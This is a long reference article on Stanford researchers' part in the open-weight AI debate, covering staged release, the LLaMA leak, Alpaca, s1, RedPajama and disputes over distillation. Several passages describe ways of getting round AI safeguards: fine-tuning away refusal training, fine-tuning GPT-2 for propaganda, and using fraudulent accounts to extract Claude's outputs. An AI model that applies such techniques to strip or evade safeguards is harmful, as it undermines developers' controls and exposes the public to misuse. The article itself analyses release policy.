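# Stanford researchers, open foundation models and the marginal-risk framework

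## Open and closed models, and the Stanford groups in the debate

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford University have shaped the debate over such models by building, or helping to build, cheap or fully open models, including Alpaca, RedPajama and Marin. They have also argued, with colleagues at Princeton and elsewhere, that the danger of a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. Princeton and Stanford researchers jointly led the 2024 paper behind this argument, and its 25 authors come from many institutions. Researchers who favor restricting release have objected to the argument, and open-weight models have become far stronger since the paper appeared.

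### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. The weights set the strength of the connections between the network's artificial neurons. Training adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the model's errors, and a finished model is essentially one setting of billions of these values. Training can be very expensive, but copying the resulting file costs almost nothing.

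Most people who use AI never handle that file. They type into a chat window, or their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program use another), and the model runs on the developer's servers. The developer can read each request, refuse it, filter the reply, close the user's account or replace the model.

Somebody who holds the weights is free of all that. In *Beyond Release* (2025), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, and colleagues including Rishi Bommasani point out that people who run a model on their own hardware keep sensitive data to themselves, can keep the same version for as long as they like, and can adapt it without restriction. Nobody monitors their use either, whether the user is a hospital or someone malicious. The need for hardware limits access somewhat. Running Llama 3.1 405B, a large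 model from Meta, requires at least eight specialized chips at roughly $25,000 each, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. But small models can run on a personal computer, and people who cannot buy the chips can rent them.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It adjusts the model's existing weights, so it needs far less data and computing than training from scratch. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again to undo this. Some developers of closed models have sold fine-tuning as a service, on their own servers and under their own rules. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't enforce such rules or recall the copies.

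### Closed, open-weight and fully open

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access, if any, through its own service, as Anthropic does with Claude. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3 in July 2026. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and recipe. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released one such model, Olmo 3, in November 2025, and in *Olmo 3* it promises "full traceability back to training data". Ai2 has continued this work, and its *Introducing Olmicro*, dated November 30, 2026, presents five small models for researchers with modest computing budgets.

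A researcher who has only a model's weights can study how the model behaves and change it, but needs to know what went into it to find out why it behaves that way or to build a better one from the beginning.

The boundaries are not always clear. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who helped build the Olmo family, treats openness as a spectrum. Lambert places Nvidia's Nemotron models in between because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of their training data. Licenses also complicate the classification. Companies that sell Kimi K3 as a hosted service need a separate agreement above a threshold of $20 million. Lambert notes that licenses with such terms are not open-source licenses.

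People nevertheless say "open source" for almost any model they can download. The term has a settled meaning in software, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, whose definition for AI also requires detailed information about the training data. Open models rarely meet this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none provides the required information about its data. Politicians, companies and journalists have used the phrase loosely throughout the debate, and people who defend or attack "open source AI" usually mean models with downloadable weights.

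### The center, the institute and the people

In March 2021, an informal group of Stanford students, faculty and researchers began what became the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), part of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). That August, more than 100 of the center's members published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report with 26 sections on topics from robotics to law. They coined the term "foundation model" for any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks.

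Stanford researchers chose the name "foundation model" after several weeks of argument and a tournament between candidates, according to *Reflections on Foundation Models* (Bommasani and Liang, 2021). They rejected "large language model" as too narrow, since the class includes models of images and proteins, and "pretrained model" because it suggested that everything of interest happened after the first round of training. They wanted a word for something unfinished that others build on, and they preferred "foundation" to "foundational" because a foundation can be shaky. Some readers took the name as a claim that these models were the basis of all AI, which Bommasani and Liang denied.

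The concern behind the term "foundation model" explains much of Stanford's later work. If thousands of applications rest on a handful of models, every flaw in those models passes down to all of them. Outsiders therefore need to inspect the models, but in 2021 they were losing the means to do so. OpenAI had not released GPT-3, the best-known model of the day, and let only a limited number of people use it through an API. Even where weights were available, hardly any academics could afford to train such a model. Bommasani and colleagues expected the gap between industry's private models and those open to the community to stay large or grow. They also noted that the field had not agreed on when a model was safe to release.

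Percy Liang, who conceived the 2021 report, is an associate professor of computer science at Stanford and directs CRFM. Bommasani led the writing with him. Tatsunori Hashimoto, another Stanford computer scientist, is relevant here mainly for Alpaca. He also co-wrote an HAI brief on China's open-weight models in December 2025. Daniel Ho is a Stanford professor who works on law and regulation. Kevin Klyman was a researcher at CRFM and a master's student when he wrote up its 2023 workshop on open models.

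CRFM ran that workshop jointly with Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, and two Princeton researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, became the group's closest collaborators. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced their own nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). Calling the group "the Stanford researchers" is therefore shorthand, and now slightly out of date.

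### How developers released models before 2023

OpenAI ran the best-known early experiment in holding weights back. In February 2019 it published only the smallest version of its language model GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (roughly, weights). It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI called this staged release. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the purpose was to allow time between releases to study risks and benefits.

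Before the last step, partners at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of text from each version. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the previous one 6.72 and the one before that 6.07. The final increase seemed low, which OpenAI gave as one reason it was more inclined to release the full model. It was comparing the new model with what people could already download, and this kind of argument was used again later. The measure was narrow, since convincing prose is only one ingredient of harm, and comparing each model only with the previous one can miss the combined effect of several steps.

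OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse in nine months of monitoring, although it conceded that it could not be aware of all threats. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, another of OpenAI's partners, had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda by doing so themselves for four ideologies. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Withholding the weights had delayed wider access by some months, and several of those groups also chose to be careful, but they were free to release their versions.

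Three years later, developers' release policies differed. Meta, EleutherAI (a volunteer collective) and BigScience (a project led by Hugging Face) favored broadly open release. OpenAI offered an API to the public, and Microsoft offered one to selected academics. Google and DeepMind published only papers about their largest models.

Liang and Bommasani, with the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the political theorist Rob Reich, thought it was a mistake to let each company make release decisions alone. They thought a single developer could do serious harm by releasing something unsafe, and that developers would do better to share what they learned because nobody knew how severe the risks were. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) divides the decision into four questions: what to release, to whom, when and how.

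They divided the "what" into things that let people use an existing model and things that let them build a new one, such as code, data and computing power. A developer can give different levels of access to an existing model by running tests on a researcher's behalf, opening an API, or handing over the weights. An API lets the developer monitor use and cut it off, while weights allow deeper research, including work on new ways of fine-tuning. They also identified a middle option, in which researchers work on the weights inside a computing environment that the developer controls.

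Under "to whom", they listed three groups: trusted colleagues, outsiders who apply and are approved, and the general public. They proposed widening access in stages, each subject to conditions, such as the model having passed a safety standard and enough time having gone by for analysis. Their list of things to consider when timing a release included which other models already exist. On "how", they wanted developers to maintain a release like software, with a channel for reporting faults.

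They proposed a review board to turn the four questions into norms. A developer would post a call describing a model, and a researcher would answer with a two- or three-page proposal setting out the goals, the kind of access needed and a plan for managing the risks. At least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, would assess the proposal, and the board would recommend approval, rejection or deferral. The developer would make the final decision but would have to overrule the board publicly. Norms would then develop case by case, like precedents.

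This document is more cautious than its authors' later reputation might suggest. Liang and colleagues wrote that even if publishing every model were acceptable in 2022, it might not remain so. By the "democratization" of AI they meant collective decisions under fair procedures, rather than giving everyone a copy. A weakness of the plan was its case-by-case approval of researchers, which works well when the developer can withdraw access from someone who breaks the terms, but much less well when any approved researcher can pass on the model file.

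### The LLaMA leak

An early test came on February 24, 2023, when Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta offered the weights under a noncommercial license to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, and decided on access case by case (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). In the 2022 proposal's terms, this was release to the middle ring, with Meta as the only reviewer.

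Meta's limits on access to the weights held for about a week, until a link to them appeared on the message board 4chan on Friday, March 3. Copies spread by torrent, a method of file sharing with no central server to shut down. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its approach. Meta also appeared to be sending takedown requests, including a copyright request to the code-hosting site GitHub, but copies remained easy to find.

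Opinions on the damage differed from the start, sometimes within one article. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* contains both the claim that harmful fine-tuning would take a fair amount of technical skill and the claim that explosives instructions or malware were "merely a question of fine-tuning". Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position of all, with the model still relatively closed to the public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried about the longer term because nobody knew the full capabilities of these models, which made each one in wide circulation another gamble.

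However the LLaMA weights spread, they helped researchers who lacked large budgets. Within weeks, a Stanford team had fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model into Alpaca, which could follow instructions.

In June two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Their letter, printed in full in Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), is fairer to openness than the title suggests. The senators granted that access to a full model allows research that closed systems do not, and that a few companies might otherwise entrench themselves. But they gave an example of what worried them. Asked to write a note in which someone poses as a person's son and begs for money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. A company can update a closed model when people abuse it, they argued, whereas bad actors will have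 LLaMA for good. (They called it "open source", which its license ruled out.)

Their main complaint was that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before the release, though it should have foreseen that the weights would spread. They asked what assessments existed, whom Meta had consulted, and whether it had considered an API or a controlled environment instead. The scam note is a weaker point than this complaint. It shows that LLaMA would do something ChatGPT would not, but not whether a swindler who can already write a begging letter gains much from the help.

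Ho raised similar questions at the Princeton–Stanford workshop a few months later. According to Stanford HAI's *How to Promote Responsible Open Foundation Models* (2023), he asked whether regulation was necessary at all, given the marginal risk of foundation models, and then whether open models needed special rules. In December he, Liang, Bommasani, Klyman, Kapoor, Narayanan and four others took the same position in a policy brief, Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023). It describes the evidence of added risk as "quite limited" and warns against rules that would fall hardest on open developers.

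The emphasis here had changed since 2022, when uncertainty about future models was a reason for developers to go slowly; now thin evidence was a reason for lawmakers to hold off. One can believe both, since a law is binding and harder to reverse than a voluntary norm. But the two positions assign the burden of proof differently, and the senators and the Stanford group also disagreed about who should bear it. The senators expected Meta to have assessed the danger before it released the weights, while Ho and his co-authors expected those who would restrict release to show first that it adds danger. The dispute ever since has been over when releasing a model's weights adds danger and who must show that it does.

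## How Alpaca was built for under $600, and why it was released

On March 13, 2023, ten days after the LLaMA weights leaked, five doctoral students and three faculty members at CRFM announced Alpaca, a small language model that could follow instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues wrote in *Alpaca* that academics had struggled to study such models because none they could easily access came close to OpenAI's. Alpaca cost less than $600 to make and, in a quick test, did about as well as a model OpenAI was selling.

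### The recipe and its price

Meta had trained LLaMA to continue text, which made it awkward to use. Willison (2023) explains in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that to get a poem about pandas from such a model, people had to type "Here is a poem about pandas:" and let it continue. Developers solve this problem with instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning the model on examples of instructions and good answers so that it does what a request asks. OpenAI had people write and rank such answers, while the Stanford team got its examples from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model.

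The team adapted a published method called Self-Instruct, starting from 175 instructions and answers written by people. For each query, a script picked three of the 175 at random, placed them below a set of rules, and had text-davinci-003 extend the three examples to a list of twenty. The rules called for varied verbs and instructions of one or two sentences, and excluded tasks that a text model can't do, such as waking the user at 5 p.m. According to the project's documentation, mirrored on Ecosyste.ms, requesting twenty instructions at a time saved a lot of money, as did generating one example per instruction instead of the two or three used in Self-Instruct. The team generated 52,000 different instructions with answers for under $500, or about a cent each.

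The students then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model, which has 7 billion parameters, on these examples. This took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 data-center chips and cost under $100 at cloud prices. The documented settings were three passes through the data in batches of 128 examples, or about 1,200 weight updates.

The $600 covers the queries to OpenAI and the rented chips, but not the team's own work, which took less than two months, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). It also excludes the larger cost of training LLaMA, which Meta had paid. Hashimoto told the newspaper that much of Alpaca's observed performance came from LLaMA, and that the base model was "still a key bottleneck". Alpaca showed that the last step was cheap for a team that already had another developer's base model and could buy answers from a finished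 model.

### The 90–89 test

The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model wrote which. They took the prompts from a set that the Self-Instruct researchers had compiled, covering things like email, social media and office software. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

Alpaca won 50.3% of the 179 comparisons. The standard error is √(0.25/179), or about 3.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 43% to 58%. A large gap in these raters' preferences is therefore unlikely, but the test can't establish that the models were equal, because the result would not be surprising even if the students really favored OpenAI's model by 56 to 44. The calculation also treats the comparisons as independent, but the five students work together and may well share tastes, so the true uncertainty is probably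 greater.

The evaluation also had problems that a larger sample would not have fixed. The raters had built Alpaca, one of the two models they were comparing. They judged replies to single requests rather than whole conversations, and they chose the reply they preferred, which was not necessarily the correct one. Taori and colleagues conceded that the test might be too small and too narrow, and that Alpaca seemed prone to making things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. In one of their own examples, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although Dodoma had replaced it about half a century earlier.

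### What imitation copies

Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether a model trained on a stronger model's answers gains its abilities or only its style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), they fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens (word fragments) of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. In another blind comparison, about 70 paid raters judged about 70% of the imitations' answers to 255 prompts to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

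On tests with right and wrong answers, the imitations did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. ChatGPT scored 31 on this test.

| Base model | Before imitation | After broad ChatGPT conversations | After ChatGPT answers to similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

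Training on 6,000 examples of the same kind as the test questions helped a good deal, but training on a far larger mixture of ordinary conversations hurt performance. The models did learn style from the mixture. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters without expertise or much time mistook confident, tidy answers for correct ones, and GPT-4 showed the same tendency when Gudibande and colleagues used it as a judge. This raises a concern about AlpacaEval, a benchmark the Alpaca group also released in 2023, because it uses a strong language model instead of human raters to choose between two answers.

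Gudibande and colleagues did not run these tests on Alpaca itself, and their teacher model was ChatGPT. But their results are a good reason to read the 90–89 score as a finding about style. The results also support Hashimoto's view that fine-tuning mostly draws out what the base model has already learned. For the question of risk, this means that Alpaca made LLaMA's own knowledge easier to get at but did not give anyone text-davinci-003's knowledge. That is a smaller change than the headlines implied, though a real one for a user who doesn't know how to prompt a model that only continues text.

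The study left open two ways for broad imitation to succeed, and developers tried both within three years. They started from much better base models, and they collected far more, and more varied, output from teacher models.

### The argument for release

The team published its data and code on the day it announced Alpaca, put a demo online, and said it hoped to release the weights. It barred commercial use because LLaMA's license forbade it, OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to develop competing models, and the team had not built adequate safeguards.

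Taori and colleagues first defended publishing Alpaca's training recipe. Doing so would reveal that a cheap instruction-following model was feasible, which people with bad intentions could exploit. But it might also spur others to work on defenses, and it would give academics a model to study. The team thought these benefits outweighed the risks. They then argued that once the recipe was public, releasing the data, code and weights would add "minimal further risk", because the recipe was so simple.

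This is marginal reasoning, about a year before Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors turned it into a framework. Its flaw, which the later debate would return to, is that the team set its own baseline by deciding to publish the recipe and then judging everything else against a world in which the recipe was already out. Any developer who publishes full instructions can say afterwards that the finished product adds little. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the decision to publish the recipe, which the team supported with a few sentences of judgment and no measurements. Even with the recipe public, the weights save effort, and many more people can download a file than could have rebuilt Alpaca, which took a competent programmer and $600.

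The team could have made a better case for publishing the recipe by pointing out that others would probably soon build something similar. Self-Instruct was public and LLaMA was circulating. Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford, told The Stanford Daily that "the race was on" as soon as LLaMA came out and that somebody was bound to be first. Hashimoto called the dataset a combination of known ideas. If they were right, withholding the recipe would have delayed a cheap LLaMA chatbot by weeks. That argument was probably good enough for a 7-billion-parameter model that got the capital of Tanzania wrong. But anyone in a race can make it, and it would work just as well for a dangerous model with a simple recipe. The case for release therefore has to consider how much harm the model could do as well as how far it advances on existing work.

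### The demo and the weights

The team set the terms of the demo, so it could add controls. It filtered out harmful content with OpenAI's moderation service and watermarked the output with a statistical trace that let others identify the text, with some probability, as Alpaca's. The team knew that people could get around both controls once they had the weights or had trained a copy, but it hoped that using them would help establish norms for releasing models, as Liang had urged the year before.

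On March 21, eight days after the announcement, the team took the demo down. It said the demo had largely served its purpose and cited hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". Gizmodo's *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs* also listed false answers as a reason, but the Stanford statement it quotes does not mention them, and the article acknowledges that nobody had explained exactly what went wrong.

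Senators Hawley and Blumenthal then repeated the claim in their June letter to Mark Zuckerberg about LLaMA, written on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They cited the Gizmodo article and wrote that Stanford had taken Alpaca down for "providing incorrect information and troubling responses". The troubling responses can fairly be inferred from the failure of the filters. But Stanford did not say that incorrect information was a reason, and the team already knew Alpaca produced it, having published examples on the first day.

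The senators worried that nobody could recall LLaMA. They could have emphasized Alpaca more in making that point, since the team had withdrawn only a web page and left the data and code on GitHub. By April 2, users there had made more than 2,400 copies of the code to work from, and a former Stanford student had published a variant, Alpaca-LoRA, that could reportedly run on a $55 hobbyist computer.

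Alpaca's own weights took longer to release because the team wanted permission from LLaMA's creators. On April 13, according to Featherless' *tatsu-lab/alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023), the team published a "weight diff" instead, a file of the differences between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's. The file is useless alone, but anyone who has LLaMA's weights can add the two together to recover Alpaca. Officially, this limited Alpaca to researchers whom Meta had approved, but the diff also worked with the leaked copies of LLaMA.

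### The same method in 2025

Liang and Hashimoto returned to the method two years later with a better base model. By then, OpenAI's o1 had shown that a model could solve harder problems by writing out long chains of reasoning before it answered, but OpenAI had not published how it trained o1. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), from Stanford and three other institutions, looked for the simplest way to get a similar effect.

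They gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and answer for each. They dropped badly formatted items and any question that either of two existing models could solve. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining examples across 50 subjects, favoring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

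The main test was the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition with 30 problems. Qwen solved 8 of them before the training and 15 after it. Budget forcing raised this to 17. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the software blocked the end signal and inserted the word "Wait", so the model continued and sometimes caught a mistake. Gemini, the teacher model, solved 18.

Two extra problems out of 30 are weak evidence for the trick. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that s1's apparent gains from longer reasoning came largely from lower scores at the short end, where a length limit cuts the model off. Models like o1, which learn to reason for longer through reinforcement learning, exceed their earlier best scores. This criticism doesn't affect the jump from 8 to 15, which came from the fine-tuning alone.

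That jump does little to refute the Berkeley study, even though AIME answers are whole numbers and style can't affect the marking.

The s1 team's grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 training answers as correct, and a set that small can't contain much mathematics anyway. Qwen had presumably learned the mathematics already, and the examples got it to work through problems at length. In this case, copying the teacher's style made the model's answers more accurate. More data also helped. A model of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples from the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, scored 72.6%, compared with 56.7% for s1.

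Muennighoff and colleagues released s1's weights, code and reasoning data. But s1 was built on Qwen, whose training data is not public, so other researchers can repeat only the final 26 minutes of training.

### The dispute over distillation

Alpaca alarmed some people simply because it was trained on another model's output, a technique called distillation. On March 14, 2023, the day after the announcement, the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that any company selling broad access to a model was "giving away your business crown jewels", because competitors could nearly clone the model from its answers. *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*, published by The Decoder, also reports his view that even if a company legally stopped others from selling such copies, they would turn up on BitTorrent. Hashimoto doubted that Alpaca would change much between companies,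 since the base model still mattered most.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude. According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges, roughly 300 times the size of Alpaca's dataset. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. Some uses went beyond copying answers. DeepSeek had Claude grade responses, which provides the scores needed for reinforcement learning. Gudibande and colleagues had noted in 2023 that they had not tried this kind of use. DeepSeek also had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which yields training data much like s1's.

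Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use on their own models. It objects to false accounts, violations of its terms of service, and rivals avoiding the cost of research. The Alpaca team used the same technique, but it bought its answers from OpenAI, said so, and kept the result noncommercial. Lichtenberg (2026) places Anthropic's accusation in a long-running argument over where fraud ends and standard practice begins.

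The numbers grew in September 2026, when Anthropic reported five campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges in all, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). ThePrint reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million of them, between May and July, to Alibaba. Also in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The advisory is carelessly written in places. It says that DeepSeek drew on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025.

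Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It did not publish the underlying records, and it has an interest in the outcome because it is a competitor and cites the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. Even if every count is right, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much of the resulting models' ability came from Claude. Measuring that would require comparing models trained with and without the data, as the Berkeley researchers did with LLaMA.

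Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. In 2023, however, Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitations of ChatGPT became less toxic and learned to decline questionable requests as it did. Both claims can be true, because a sample of ordinary conversations includes refusals, whereas a company that collects only coding and reasoning examples will gather few of them.

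By July 2026 the dispute had turned to open weights. Moonshot had released Kimi K3, and OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly asked the US government to restrict open models made through unauthorized distillation. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter against premature restrictions. Arnal Dayaratna, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, sided with the signatories in *In Defense of Open Models* (2026), arguing that closed developers already control who uses their models and can limit, monitor and ban accounts themselves. Dayaratna adds that similar behavior in two models does not prove that one was copied from the other. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

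Dayaratna's remedy is incomplete, because a developer can police its own accounts but not the answers its customers have already received. Martindale says it is harder to stop people from buying third parties' conversations. In 2023, the Berkeley researchers took some 50,000 ChatGPT dialogues from a public website where users had shared them, without sending OpenAI a single query. Keeping a model's weights private therefore doesn't keep all of its abilities private, and anyone who judges an open release against closed models has to account for the abilities that others can already copy from their outputs.

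## RedPajama and the missing training data

Alpaca and s1 both started from base models whose developers had released the weights but not the training data. If such a model gives biased answers about a group of people, researchers can't search the training text for the source of the bias. They also can't repeat the training, either exactly or with one part changed to see its effect.

Missing training data also makes test scores harder to trust. A model trained on a test's questions may have memorized the answers, and outsiders cannot check this directly without the training text. For example, nobody outside Alibaba can search Qwen's training data for the 2024 AIME problems, so it is hard to know whether memorization contributed to s1's score.

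### Rebuilding LLaMA's training set

Meta's paper on LLaMA described seven sources of training text in about a paragraph each. On April 17, 2023, five weeks after Alpaca, Together AI and several partners published RedPajama, an attempt to rebuild the collection from those descriptions and let anyone download it. They planned to train their own models on it next. Willison took LLaMA's popularity, despite its ban on commercial use, as a sign of strong demand for a fully open alternative.

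Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, put the first version at about 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | What the team kept |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 878 | Five snapshots, filtered for quality |
| C4, an existing filtered web dataset | 175 | The English version as published |
| GitHub | 59 | Code under three permissive licenses, minus low-quality files |
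| arXiv | 28 | Scientific papers without comments or bibliographies |
| Books | 26 | Out-of-copyright books and, at first, Books3 |
| Wikipedia | 24 | The edition of March 20, 2023 |
| Stack Exchange | 20 | Questions and ranked answers from the 28 largest sites |

Web pages account for 87% of the total, so the Common Crawl filter matters most. The team first ran the pages through CCNet, an existing program that removes duplicates. CCNet then uses a small language model trained on Wikipedia to measure how predictable each page's wording is, and sorts the pages into three groups by this measure. The team discarded the group least like Wikipedia. The team then took 38 million web addresses that Wikipedia cites, downloaded 300,000 of the pages, and trained a classifier to recognize such pages. It dropped any page that scored below 0.25.

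Meta had not described its own classifier or cutoff. The RedPajama team chose a cutoff of 0.25 because it left about as much text as Meta had reported, though not necessarily the same pages. The team also deliberately used different Common Crawl snapshots, dating from 2019 to 2023, while Meta's five dated from 2017 to 2020.

The team copied Books3, a collection of books, from an earlier open dataset because Meta listed it as a source. The team later withdrew it, and Weber and colleagues say only that this was "due to copyright issues". They also disclaim liability for any infringement in the rest of the data and ask users to follow the license of each part. As with model weights, removing the official copy did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

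Publishing training data carries a legal risk that a company can reduce by not disclosing it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, name copyright lawsuits as one reason developers disclose so little about their training data. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion.

### Stanford's share and Liang's company

Together AI led RedPajama, though people sometimes list it among Stanford's models. Thirteen of the RedPajama paper's 19 authors give Together AI as an affiliation. Three of those thirteen (Liang, Christopher Ré and Daniel Fu) also list Stanford. Together AI's *RedPajama-INCITE-Chat-3B-v1* names CRFM and Ré's research group, Hazy Research, among about eight partners, but does not specify what each did on the data.

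It is clearer who contributed what to the models that followed. Together AI credits CRFM with the HELM benchmarks used to test them, and credits Stanford and itself with FlashAttention, which speeds up part of a model's arithmetic. The training code came from EleutherAI. Together AI (2023) says it trained the models with a laboratory at the Université de Montréal, on supercomputer time obtained with EleutherAI and LAION, another group that works on open AI. Stanford's identifiable contribution was thus mostly tools and people who also had a second employer.

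Liang and Ré also co-founded Together AI, which AI Engineer's *Agents at Scale* (2026) describes as a cloud platform for training, customizing and serving open models. Liang also advises Common Crawl, according to *Percy Liang*, a profile on its website.

A company that rents out computers for running open models benefits when good open models are plentiful, and would lose business if governments restricted them. Liang's connection to such a company is relevant because he has co-written much of the policy work discussed in this reference. The connection is a reason to check the evidence in that work carefully, as with Anthropic's claims about distillation, but it doesn't show that the evidence is wrong.

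### How close the copy came

To test the copied training set, the partners used it to train models with about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, called RedPajama-INCITE. They trained them on the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The larger run used 3,072 chips and about a trillion tokens.

Summit was free to the project but awkward to use. Its processors were unusual, so the team had to rebuild standard software for them. Its Nvidia V100 chips also lacked a number format that makes modern training stable, so the team had to use an older format and make smaller adjustments to the weights at each step.

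The 3-billion-parameter model beat open models of similar size, though it was trained on roughly two to three times as much text. The 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 43.1 on HELM's 16 core tasks, compared with 47.2 for LLaMA 7B. Weber and colleagues attribute the gap to tasks that HELM scores by comparing the probabilities a model gives to right and wrong answers, and call the results on other tasks comparable. Their figures only partly support this, since four tasks of that type account for about 60% of the gap and LLaMA still leads by an average of about two points on the other twelve.

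The two models tied at 68.8 on a second set of eight tests, but only because LLaMA scored strangely low on one test of easy science questions. LLaMA scored higher on six of the other seven, and it leads by more than two points if the low score is excluded. An instruction-tuned version of INCITE did beat LLaMA on HELM, but LLaMA had not been instruction-tuned.

The model trained on RedPajama achieved most of LLaMA's performance, but the experiment can't show how closely the data matched Meta's. Weber and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to both the old number format and differences in the data, and they could not separate the two effects. Doing so would require training the same model in the same way on Meta's original data, which only Meta could do.

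The European Open Source AI Index, which rates models on how much their developers publish, describes the code for the INCITE models' data as exemplary but the code for training them as harder to find. The dataset's size was also an obstacle. In *What's in the RedPajama-Data-1T LLM training set*, Willison (2023) looked at the list of 2,084 files, totaling 2.67 terabytes, and decided not to download them all.

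### Version 2 and later datasets

The second version, released about half a year after the first, let users select good text themselves instead of doing it for them. The team processed 84 Common Crawl snapshots in five languages, kept nearly everything, and attached measurements to the pages that looked better. The full collection has 113 billion documents and over 100 trillion tokens. Keeping only the two groups of pages closest to Wikipedia and removing exact duplicates leaves about 30 trillion tokens.

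There are more than 40 of these measurements, which the team calls quality signals. Some are simple statistics, such as the share of words with no letters or the share of a page taken up by repeated phrases. Others flag words and websites on blocklists, or estimate how closely a page resembles Wikipedia or a book. A developer can combine them into a filter without processing the raw web again. In *RedPajama-Data-v2*, Together AI warns against training on the collection without filtering and argues that the best filter depends on the model's purpose.

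To show that filtering with the signals could produce "wildly different model performance", Weber and colleagues trained small models, with 468 million parameters each, on differently filtered versions of the dataset. But the average scores ranged only from 35.3 to 37.6, and one unfiltered snapshot scored 36.4, better than several of the filtered sets. RefinedWeb, a rival dataset, averaged slightly more, at 37.9, but the best selection from version 2 ranked above it when the team ranked the datasets on each test and combined the ranks. That selection also beat another rival, FineWeb, which averaged 36.5. With models of 1.6 billion parameters, RefinedWeb scored higher, by 52.0 to 50.0. The team concedes that all these models are relatively small, so the results suggest only that a well-filtered version 2 could compete with other web datasets.

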